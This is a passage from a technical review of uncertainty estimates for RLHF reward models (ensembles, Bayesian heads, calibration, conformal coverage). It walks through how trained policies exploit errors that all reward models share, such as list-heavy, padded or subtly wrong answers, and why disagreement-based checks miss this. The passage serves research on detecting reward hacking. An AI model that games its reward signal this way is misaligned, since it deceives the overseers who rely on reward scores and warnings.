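| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| True difference | | | | 1 | −1 |

Every member of the ensemble correctly scores A exactly 1 point above B. The members' scores differ only by an arbitrary constant, but this makes the ensemble look very unsure about A and B. A rule that calls in a human whenever the standard deviation exceeds 2 would flag all three responses for no good reason.

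The constants also undermine conservative rules that use the lowest score. Member 5 gives the lowest score to every response here, so the worst case over the five models is always member 5's score.

Developers can fix this in two ways. They can centre the scores, either by subtracting each member's average score for the prompt or, as *RewardUQ* does, by training the members to keep their scores near zero. Or they can measure the spread of score differences between responses, where constants cancel. Constants also cancel in predicted preference probabilities, but the spread of those probabilities nearly vanishes when one response scores much higher than the other. If two members give score differences of 5 and 10 points, both predicted probabilities are above 99%.

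Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models under identical conditions and scored pairs of responses from a standard benchmark on a scale of 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the median variance across the models was 4.44 for the better response's score, but 0.01 for the difference between the two responses' scores. On chat questions, the figures were 3.81 and 1.38. If the models' errors on the two responses had been independent and equally large, taking differences would have doubled the variance. Most of the disagreement in the raw scores was therefore common to both responses.

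Neither remedy helps with response C. The members all score C about 2 points above B, so an interval of two standard deviations runs from about 1.9 to 2.1, but the true difference is −1. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write evasive lists, and the interval would be too narrow to reveal the error.

### Early tests on language models

The early experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used models that are tiny by today's standards, but they set the terms of the debate.

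Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on human comparisons of summaries. Each copy had a new, randomly initialized last layer and its own version of the data, in which each comparison counted either twice or not at all. They then used disagreement among the copies to decide what to label, picking from every 16 random comparisons the one on which the copies' predicted probabilities varied most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

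To see why, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a reward model trained on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, so they could calculate the ensemble's error on every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13% of the variation. Disagreement was therefore a poor guide to which predictions were wrong, even though the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated: summaries with a predicted 80% chance of winning won about 80% of the time. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model.

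Asghari and colleagues needed far fewer labels than their baseline, but that baseline was a single pass of RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of ensemble disagreement.

The most encouraging early results came from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A 7-billion-parameter gold model took the place of people and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in the random start of the last layer and the order of the data. The policy was optimised on one of three rewards:

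$$\bar r, \qquad \min_k r_k, \qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K (r_k-\bar r)^2.$$

The minimum and the variance penalty are conservative because disagreement lowers the reward.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% with the flipped labels. The two conservative rewards showed no overoptimisation, while the plain mean did when labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the conservative rewards reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

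Coste and colleagues also tracked the disagreement during training with noisy labels. The variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. So disagreement rises when a policy exploits the errors of individual members, and a penalty can limit the increase.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a more sceptical conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, were about 71% accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, varying by less than a percentage point. Yet when two of them each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the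 time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they didn't.

That extra diversity improved the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues had a single reward model and each ensemble pick the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare each pick with an ordinary summary. The pick won 85.3% of the time for the single model, 87.3% for an ensemble of five models that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% for an ensemble of five with different pretraining seeds.

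Even the better ensemble failed when its members all rewarded the same pattern. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, though, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but far from the data, the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

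### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this problem into a formula. Suppose each member's error on a response is $c + u_k$, where $c$ is common to all members and $u_k$ is its own independent part. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of } \bar r) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = \mathrm{Var}(u).$$

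Averaging the members' rewards reduces the error specific to each member, $u$, but not the error they all share, $c$. Their disagreement, measured by the sample variance $s^2$, reflects only $u$. If $\mathrm{Var}(c)=1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u)=0.25$, the average of five members has an error variance of 1.05, but the expected $s^2$ is only 0.25. With fifty members, the error variance is still above 1. If instead $\mathrm{Var}(c)=0$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u)=4$, the expected $s^2$ is 4, but the average of five members has an error variance of only 0.8.

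If the errors of any two ensemble members have correlation $\rho$, then averaging $K$ members reduces the variance only as much as averaging $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab found that panels of four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an infinite panel would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true equivalent for four models may be higher than 1.5, because the study measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

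No statistic computed from the members' scores alone can reveal an error that all the members share. If the true reward of a response were higher by any amount $h$ and every member's error were lower by $h$, the scores would stay the same. The table of scores for A, B and C would therefore be identical if C really were 2 points better than B. Telling the two cases apart requires either information from outside the ensemble, such as a human label, or an assumption about the shared error.

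Afrin and Shihab also tested whether conservative rules lead to better answers. Five reward models were used to pick from 32 attempts at each of 120 maths problems. Using all five raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over single models and reduced the inflation of the winning scores. But taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement did not reliably produce better picks than taking the plain mean. Only 3% of the attempts were correct, which made differences hard to detect. The result still suggests that the large gains from conservative rules in 2023 may not carry over to other tasks.

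*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that disagreement can also fail as a measure of missing knowledge. In one test, which resembles the earlier example of the Welsh legal answers, a label is positive with a probability of either 90% or 10%, and the data give no hint which. The best single prediction is 50%, so well-trained networks all learn to predict 50% and therefore agree, even though they can't determine which probability is correct. The disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the correct value on the same scale stayed at 0.368.

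That result applies when training determines the members' prediction for the doubtful case. A reward model trained on one fixed dataset is often closer to the other situation Young analyses, in which many predictions fit the data equally well. For example, the earlier reward model had weights $a$ for length and $b$ for bullet points, and its labels showed only that $a+b=1$. Because the two features always rose together in the data, each training step changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. Every member ends up with $a+b=1$ but keeps its initial value of $a-b$.

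If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the members' values of $a$ have standard deviation $\alpha/\sqrt2$. For a pair that differs only by one unit of length, the error bar is 0.07 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 2.1 with $\alpha = 3$, though the labels are the same. Young proves the general version for linear models fitted by least squares. The members disagree only about directions the data didn't cover, which is where they should disagree, but the size of the disagreement depends on $\alpha$, a setting of the training software.

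### Retraining the members every round

In continual training, developers would probably *warm-start* the members (continue from last round's weights) and train them all on the same new labels. This can make the members less diverse. In the same example, suppose the next policy writes long answers without bullet points, and people label 100 pairs that differ only in length. All the members now learn $a$ from those labels, so they stop disagreeing about it.

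Much of that is as it should be, because the labels contain information about $a$. But 100 labels only determine it to within a standard error of about 0.23. Members that train to convergence on the same labels all reach the same estimate, so their spread is zero, and a warm start never restores it. Giving each member its own resampled data, as Gleave and Irving did, would produce a spread of about the right size. But in their experiments, resampling improved the correlation between disagreement and error only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. Resampling also can't remove the bias that comes from using past results to choose what to label, since every member's data would contain it.

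Research outside RLHF suggests that training can make ensemble members' predictions either more alike or less alike. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), which uses satellite images, warns that separate heads on a frozen network can drift towards similar predictions when they learn from the same labels with the same objective. By contrast, in *Continual Learning Beyond a Single Model* (2022), image classifiers learned tasks one after another, and their predictions on the first task diverged as they forgot it. A reward ensemble trained only on the newest labels could therefore agree too much about the current policy's responses and disagree about older kinds of response that people had already judged. Training on the labels from all rounds should reduce the forgetting, but it gives the members even more data in common.

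Unlike a fixed ensemble, a retrained one can correct errors that all its members share, because fresh labels supply outside evidence. A penalty on disagreement steers the policy towards responses on which the members agree, so the new labels test their shared predictions. However, responses on which the members disagree then get few labels, so the disagreement may persist.

How these effects balance out for reward models is an open question. Coste and colleagues asked in 2023 whether their gains would survive periodic retraining on fresh human data. Afrin and Shihab's guarantees hold even when a search reacts to earlier scores, but only if the members' errors stay within the assumed bounds at every step. They warn that the errors can exceed those bounds when the policy and the judges change together. Developers could preserve some diversity by restarting the members from different pretrained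 models each round, or by continuing to pull each head towards its own starting weights. Either method would take more computing time or make the members fit the new labels less closely.

### A useful ranking without coverage

Even an ideal ensemble's range of estimates covers the truth less often than it may seem to. If the true reward difference behaves like a sixth draw from the same source as five members' estimates, it is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ordering, so it falls outside the members' range one time in three. Under the same assumption, an ensemble would need 39 members for its range to cover the truth 95% of the time. Training the members with different random seeds is also no reason to think that the truth comes from the same source as their estimates.

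In practice coverage can be far worse. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested ensembles that predict a robot's movements. For long predictions, intervals that should have contained the truth 68% of the time did so only 15% of the time, even though the members had trained independently. That was still about twice the coverage of an ensemble whose members shared most of their layers. Multiplying the error bars by a fitted constant helped, but on a model that had never seen the test data, the correction succeeded in only 17 of 36 cases.

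Disagreement does provide a guarantee in the other direction. For any true reward difference $d^*$ and members' estimates $d_1,\dots,d_K$ with mean $\bar d$,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K(d_k-d^*)^2 = (\bar d-d^*)^2 + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K(d_k-\bar d)^2.$$

The left side is the members' average squared error, and the last term is their disagreement. Since the remaining term can't be negative, the average squared error is always at least as large as the disagreement. If two members estimate a difference as 3 and −1, at least one of them is off by 2 or more. For response C, the average squared error is about 9 and the disagreement is 0.004, so the disagreement is a valid lower bound but too low to be useful.

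The same holds on average over all the policy's outputs. High average disagreement proves that the members are making large errors, though their mean score may be much more accurate. But members can also agree while making large errors, so low average disagreement can't replace labels on the policy's current outputs.

Developers can use disagreement to rank pairs even if the error bars are the wrong size. If they can afford human labels for only 1% of the pairs, the ranking helps as long as the disputed pairs contain more errors than random ones, and Gleave and Irving's correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 suggest that they do. Developers would still need to label a few randomly chosen pairs, because the ranking would put pairs like B and C last.

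## Bayesian reward heads and what their posterior promises

An ensemble's error bar depends on how its members happened to start and train. A Bayesian reward head needs only one model. It estimates which other last-layer weights would fit the labels nearly as well, and how much their scores would differ. Another claim made for Bayesian methods is that their conclusions stay valid whatever rule developers use to stop collecting data. If that held without conditions, a Bayesian head might be all that continual training needs.

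### From a prior to an error bar

Take the features as fixed, and let $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ be the feature difference between two responses. The head's reward difference is then $\theta^\top z$, where $\theta$ is the list of last-layer weights. Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over $\theta$ before any labels arrive. The usual choice makes each weight normal around zero with variance $1/\lambda$. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the labels gives the *posterior*:

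$$p(\theta \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; e^{-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2}\prod_i \sigma(\theta^\top z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's in comparison $i$.

The logistic function leaves this distribution without a simple formula, so practitioners use the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces it with a bell curve fitted at its peak. They first find the peak $\hat\theta$, which amounts to ordinary reward-model training with a penalty on large weights. Then they measure how sharply the log posterior curves there. With $p_i = \sigma(\hat\theta^\top z_i)$, the curvature is the Hessian matrix

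$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top .$$

The approximate posterior is normal with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, so the standard deviation of any reward difference is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$.

Each comparison adds curvature along its own feature difference, scaled by $p_i(1-p_i)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model predicts 50% and only about 0.01 when it predicts 99%, so a comparison whose label the model already predicts confidently adds little information about the size of the reward gap.

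Take the earlier reward model with weight $a$ for length and $b$ for bullet points, whose labelled pairs all differ by one unit of both features and so show only that $a+b$ is about 1. With 10,000 such pairs and $\lambda = 1$, the Hessian is about

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1967 & 1966\\ 1966 & 1967\end{pmatrix}.$$

| How the first response differs from the second | Estimated reward difference | Standard deviation |
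|---|---|---|
| One more unit of length and of bullet points | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| One more unit of length | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| One more unit of length, one fewer of bullet points | 0 | 1.41 |

The head's posterior is very narrow for the kind of pair people labelled and wide for other kinds. The 95% interval for one unit of length without bullet points runs from −0.9 to 1.9, which is a useful warning if the next policy writes long answers without them.

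But the width of that uncertainty comes from the prior. On the same labels, the 0.71 would be 7.1 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.07 with $\lambda = 100$. Ensembles have the same problem with their starting weights. If those weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the members end up with the same spread as a Bayesian head with $\lambda = 1/\alpha^2$.

Once new labels arrive, the Bayesian head does better than the ensemble, whose spread fell to zero. If people label 100 pairs that differ only in length and pick the longer answer 73% of the time, the head's standard deviation for $a$ falls from 0.71 to 0.21, which is about right.

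### Dropping the Hessian's weights

The factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ change whenever $\hat\theta$ changes, so an exact Hessian requires another pass over all the comparisons after every update. Some implementations, including the one in *RewardUQ*, set every factor to 1. Each new comparison then adds its own $zz^\top$ to the matrix, so developers can update it without reprocessing the old data.

This makes the error bars too narrow where there are plenty of labels. The true factor never exceeds a quarter, so the shortcut gives every comparison at least four times its proper weight and at least halves the standard deviation in well-covered directions. In the example, 0.02 becomes 0.01. If the model predicted 99% for most pairs, the error bars would be about ten times too narrow. Multiplying all the error bars by a constant doesn't fix this, because the shortcut leaves the 0.71 and the 1.41 almost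 unchanged, and the constant would inflate them too.

*RewardUQ* also applies the formula to each response's features separately and combines the two error bars to bound a preference. This errs in the other direction, making the bound too wide, because features that both responses share cancel in the difference but still widen each error bar.

The Bayesian head scored highest in most of the settings that *RewardUQ* compared, on a metric that rewards confident correct rankings and penalises confident wrong ones. An ensemble of small heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons. Both methods did well on frozen networks that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, but did worse than adapter ensembles and dropout on general-purpose networks. The posterior treats the frozen network's features as known, so it includes none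 of the uncertainty from learning them. The comparison used a fixed benchmark, with no policy adapting to the reward model.

### Early Bayesian reward models

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) uses *Laplace-LoRA*, which applies the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters throughout the network. The score is not linear in the adapter weights, so the method uses a linear approximation around their trained values. The formula for the standard deviation then stays the same, except that the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights replaces the features.

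The reward model had only 70 million parameters and was trained on preference labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the response with the highest predicted reward was selected after subtracting a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation or variance. This penalty reduced overoptimisation, and adding Laplace penalties to an ensemble also improved its results.

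That combination assumes that the members' errors are independent. If five members each have a variance of 1, the formula gives their average a variance of 0.2. The earlier tests on panels of real reward models imply an error correlation of 0.56, which would make the variance 0.65.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, reached almost the same formula without a prior. Let $e$ be the last-layer features of one response, and let $M = \lambda I + \sum ee^\top$, summed over every response in the preference data. Their theorem states that, with probability $1-\delta$,

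$$|r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)| \le b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e} + \text{constant}.$$

The theorem behind this apparent guarantee assumes an infinitely wide network, and in practice Zhang and colleagues drop the constant. They also choose $b^2$ from 1, 5, 10 and 15 according to how well training goes, so $b$ no longer corresponds to any stated probability.

The matrix $M$ is also flawed because it adds up single responses, while comparisons only determine differences between responses. If people only compared answers of equal length, their choices would provide no information about the weight on length, yet length would still look thoroughly covered in $M$.

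The method worked well as a warning signal. In a test with 7-billion-parameter reward and policy models and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the uncertainty rose as the reward model's score drifted from the gold score. It tracked that drift better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy against the weights in the region that gave its outputs the lowest *average* reward relative to some reference answers. This is much less cautious than penalising every response, because a policy's average reward can be well known even when no single response's reward is. In the length-and-bullets example, the value of one extra unit of length has a standard deviation of 0.71, as does the value of one extra unit of bullet points. But if half the policy's answers have the extra length and half have the extra bullet points, the average gain is $(a+b)/2$,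 with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

The resulting policy beat one trained with standard PPO by 31% to 20% on dialogue prompts, where the rest were ties, and by 75% to 18% on summaries. GPT-4 judged the pairs, and people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted. Much of the advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference answers. Against PPO with the same references, the lead was 55% to 39% on 100 prompts, a gap that could be due to chance.

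### Bayesian reward models in 2026

Newer models build the distribution into training instead of adding it afterwards. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put example comparisons in the reward model's input so that users can change its standards without retraining. The model gives each response a utility and a confidence score. The scores for a pair of responses define a Beta distribution over the probability that a person prefers the first. The mean of this distribution, $\mu$, is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and $\tau$ sets how tightly the distribution concentrates.

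Training balances fit to the labels against a penalty, with weight $\lambda_N$, for leaving a uniform prior. If the network could choose $\mu$ and $\tau$ freely for one labelled pair, the best values would be

$$\tau^* = 2 + \frac{1}{\lambda_N}, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{1 + 1/\lambda_N}{2 + 1/\lambda_N}.$$

With $\lambda_N = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and a single label moves the probability from 50% to 67%. But Hong and colleagues set $\lambda_N = 0.1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the input, so the confidence largely reflects this training setting. With eight examples, $\mu^*$ is 98.8% and $\tau^*$ is 82, as if people had judged that pair 80 times with the same result.

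The model is still useful. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the same as an ordinary reward model's 70.2%. When the examples mixed two opposing standards, the model's choices followed the mixture with an average error of 7.6 percentage points. A small policy trained on maths problems with this model as the reward scored 53.8% on the MATH500 test, compared with 51.4% with an ordinary reward model. With a stronger prior penalty, the score was only 50.2%.

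In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) treat both the features and the last-layer weights as random variables. Each response activates a few nonnegative factors, and priors that favour small values push unhelpful factors towards zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 68.8% to 74.2% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 training comparisons. On deliberately difficult pairs, where the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

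These improvements in the scores are real, and a reward model that relies less on length is harder to exploit, but they are weak evidence about the error bars. The penalty that ties the factors to their priors has a weight of 0.00001, compared with 1 in the standard Bayesian objective, so the method works more like regularisation than like a calculation of the uncertainty that remains given the labels. The main experiments also measure accuracy and robustness, not how often an interval contains the true value.

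### Does a Bayesian need to worry about stopping?

The argument that a Bayesian posterior is immune to how pairs are chosen and when training stops starts with Bayes' rule. The probability of a whole training run is a product of the probabilities of each label, of the loop selecting that pair, and of the developers then continuing or stopping. Selection and stopping depend only on past data, so given that data, their probabilities are the same under every candidate $\theta$. These factors cancel, and the posterior is the same whether the developers planned 1,000 labels or stopped there because they liked the result.

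This requires that choices depend on $\theta$ only through recorded data. If users tend to rate an answer only when they like it, the probability of getting a label depends on the reward and does not cancel from the posterior.

The second step concerns how often the posterior is right. Suppose $\theta$ is a random draw from the prior and the labels follow the assumed model. Let $C_T$ be the 95% *credible interval* (a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability) at the round $T$ when the developers stop. Then

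$$P(\theta \in C_T) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\theta \in C_T \mid \text{data up to } T)\big] = 0.95,$$

whatever rule determined $T$.

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, prove general versions of both steps for Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. But the 95% is an average over truths drawn from the prior, so it may not hold for the one truth in a given training run.

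Suppose two response styles are equally good, and a developer stops as soon as the 95% credible interval for their reward difference excludes zero. With a weak prior, this interval is nearly the same as an ordinary confidence interval, so it wrongly excludes zero at the rates in the earlier table, which are 37% with 100 looks and 100% with no limit on looks. Coverage averaged over the prior is still 95%, because an exact tie has prior probability zero and the interval covers some other true differences more than 95% of the time. But near-ties are probably common late in RLHF, so a policy may spend much of its training on comparisons for which this average is least informative about actual coverage.

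The Bayesian guarantee also applies only to the round at which the developers stop. If they report an interval every round and never stop, some interval will eventually exclude the true value, even if the prior is exactly right.

De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, simulated a standard Bayesian test of whether an effect exists, to compare how accurate its odds are on average over the prior and for a fixed true effect. They stopped sampling when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 samples. When they drew the true effect from the prior, the odds were accurate, with results at 10-to-1 odds ten times as common when the effect was real as when it was not. When they fixed the effect at 0.3 standard deviations, the odds were only slightly off for a fixed sample size, but considerably overstated the evidence with optional stopping. Other fixed values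 gave similar results.

A Bayesian can reply that nobody knows the fixed truth, so an average over plausible truths is the right standard. De Heide and Grünwald accept this for people who believe their priors enough to bet on them. They asked several Bayesians who use a popular default prior whether they would take a bet that was favourable under that prior, and most declined.

The prior on a reward head would probably fare no better. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a typical feature difference has length 20. Before any training on labels, the prior implies an 82% chance that more than 99% of people would prefer the same response in a given pair. Few developers believe that. They chose the prior because it is convenient and seems to work.

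Continual training can also change the prior. De Heide and Grünwald describe a regression prior that depends on the experiment's design, so adding three pots of wheat to a fertiliser trial changes the prior beliefs attributed to the experimenter. Similarly, when a reward model's features are retrained, the same Gaussian prior over the last-layer weights implies different beliefs about rewards, and these depend partly on labels from earlier rounds.

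A wrong likelihood does more damage, because the cancellation no longer protects the posterior. In the earlier reward model, which gives a fixed number of points per word, labels on short answers concentrate the posterior for that number on a positive value, while labels on very long answers concentrate it on a negative one. The conclusion now depends on which answers were labeled, and Bayes' rule still does not account for that choice.

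One Bayesian result holds for a fixed truth, even with a poor prior on the alternative. If the null hypothesis is a single exact value and is true, the chance that the Bayes factor *ever* reaches 20 to 1 against it is at most 5%. Requiring 20 to 1 is a stricter test than checking whether a credible interval excludes zero. For normal data with a standard normal prior on the effect, after 10,000 observations an average 1.96 standard errors from zero gives a Bayes factor of about 15 to 1 in *favour* of zero. Reaching 20 to 1 against it takes 3.9 standard errors. The 5% bound holds because the Bayes factor is a martingale when the null is true, and the same property makes it possible to turn a posterior into a confidence sequence.

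### A local fit on frozen features

Even if the prior and the Bradley–Terry assumption are right, the Laplace approximation can misstate a reward head's uncertainty because it uses only the posterior's shape near its peak. Suppose people have labelled 20 pairs of responses that differ by one unit of some feature, and they chose the response with more of it all 20 times. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the exact 95% interval for that feature's weight runs from about 3 to 24, while the Laplace interval runs from −1.7 to 13. The Laplace interval includes negative weights, which would mean that people dislike the feature, even though the labels all but rule that out. It also excludes many large values that remain plausible.

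The approximation is much better with thousands of mixed labels. It is worst when labels are few and unanimous, as they may be for a behaviour the policy has just learned. In Laplace-LoRA, the posterior may also have many peaks, and the approximation describes only one of them.

The frozen features are a more serious problem. The earlier pair of proofs, one correct and one subtly wrong, have identical features, so $z = 0$ and the standard deviation $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$ is zero. Whatever the prior, the head predicts with no uncertainty that the two proofs are equally good. Even if mathematicians labeled that pair a thousand times and always chose the correct proof, the prediction would stay at 50% and its standard deviation at zero. A policy that learns to write such wrong proofs gets full reward and never triggers a warning.

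Retraining the features could enable the network to detect the flaw. But it would also change every $z_i$ in the Hessian, so developers would have to recompute the matrix from all the old comparisons and lose the low-compute updates that dropping the weights had made possible.

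## Calibration and conformal coverage compared with validity under adaptive sampling

Ensembles and Bayesian heads produce error bars whose width depends on arbitrary settings, such as the starting weights or the prior. Developers can instead collect human labels, measure how far off the reward model is, and adjust its error bars to match. Researchers call the result "calibrated" or claim "guaranteed coverage", but these terms refer to several different guarantees, most of which can fail once the policy starts to exploit the reward model.

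### Four promises

*Calibration on a test set* is about groups of predictions. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response in a pair. The reward model is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(\text{person prefers the first response} \mid \hat p = p) = p.$$

*Conformal coverage* is about one new case. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to build a set $C(X)$ of plausible labels for a new case $X$ with unknown label $Y$, such that

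$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted miss rate, say 10%. The new case and the labelled ones must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.

*Long-run coverage* is coverage averaged over time. Online conformal methods update the prediction set after every label. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the set misses the label at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. These methods make the average of $e_1, \dots, e_T$ approach $\alpha$ as $T$ grows, for any sequence of data, even one picked by an adversary.

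*Anytime-valid coverage* requires the set $C_T$ to satisfy $P(\theta \in C_T) \ge 1-\alpha$ at the time $T$ when developers stop and act, whatever rule they use to choose $T$ from the data so far. The target $\theta$ can be a future label or a fixed quantity, such as a reward difference.

| Promise | What it needs | A case that keeps it but breaks the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on a test set | Test pairs that resemble later pairs | Bounds of 49% and 51% for every pair, when the true rates are all 10% or 90% |
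| Conformal coverage | A new case exchangeable with the labelled ones | An interval that covers 90% of ratings for the first policy's outputs, but 40% for every later policy's |
| Long-run coverage | A label after every case | Every possible value nine times in a row, then an empty set, and so on |
| Anytime-valid coverage | Labels that are fair draws, given the past | (Last in the list, but reporting every possible value each time would keep it and be useless) |

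The trick with empty sets is a variant of one in *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021). It achieves exactly the 90% target coverage overall, but coverage is zero for a developer who stops on an empty set.

Conformal coverage doesn't protect against badly timed stopping, even if the data distribution never changes. In *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026) simulated streams of 100,000 draws from a normal distribution and kept updating a conformal interval with a 90% target. The interval's true coverage drifted above and below 90%. Its lowest value in each stream averaged 83.8%, compared with 89.0% for a version designed to be valid no matter when sampling stops. That version still requires independent draws from a single distribution, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a changing policy.

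### Calibration on fixed data

Test sets usually have one label per pair, so nobody can compare a single predicted probability with the truth. The standard solution is to sort the predictions into bins and compare averages. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ pairs, with an average prediction of $\bar p_m$, and people preferred the first response in a share $f_m$ of them, the *expected calibration error* is

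$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|f_m - \bar p_m\big|.$$

If a reward model predicts an 80% chance that people will prefer the first response in each of a thousand pairs, and they prefer it in 700, its predictions for those pairs are 10 percentage points too high.

*RewardUQ* extends the idea to error bars. Intervals for the rewards of two responses imply a lower and an upper bound on the preference probability. With pairs binned by their lower bound, and $\ell_m$ the average lower bound in bin $m$, the *expected bound calibration error* is

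$$\mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\max(\ell_m - f_m,\, 0).$$

Counting every pair in both orders means this formula also checks the upper bounds, because the upper bound for one order is 1 minus the lower bound for the reverse order.

A low EBCE is weak evidence of coverage. EBCE never penalises bounds for being too wide, so bounds of 0% and 100% always give an EBCE of zero. It also compares only averages. Suppose a reward model predicts 50% for every pair, with bounds of 49% and 51%, while the true rate is 90% for half the pairs and 10% for the other half. The average rate is 50%, so both ECE and EBCE are zero, but the bounds don't contain the true rate for any pair.

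*RewardUQ* used these metrics to compare four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen network
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters
- a Bayesian linear head
- dropout, with 20 random masks, in a policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model

The networks started either from Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters already trained as reward models. The adapter and dropout methods need more computing power, so they were used only on networks with up to 4 billion parameters. The training sets were UltraFeedback and two larger ones, Skywork with 77,000 comparisons and Tulu 3 with 273,000. The final test was RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning questions.

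To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. With accuracy $a$, and with $c_+$ and $c_-$ the shares of all pairs on which the model is confidently right and confidently wrong, the score is

$$\frac{c_+}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{c_-}{(1-a) + 0.2a}.$$

A model scores about 0.58 if it is 80% accurate, confidently right on 60% of pairs and confidently wrong on 5%. The score depends on the width of the intervals. *RewardUQ* used two standard deviations on each side for the small heads and dropout but half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head, so the ranking partly reflects these choices.

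No method was best in every case. The starting network (Skywork or plain Qwen3) and its size mattered more than the method. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with ECE typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, though EBCE rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The low values partly reflect selection, because the researchers favoured settings with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01 on validation data.

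This suggests that developers would benefit more from a better starting network than from more sophisticated error bars. But the researchers deliberately left out any training loop, to separate the quality of the error bars from the complications of reinforcement learning.

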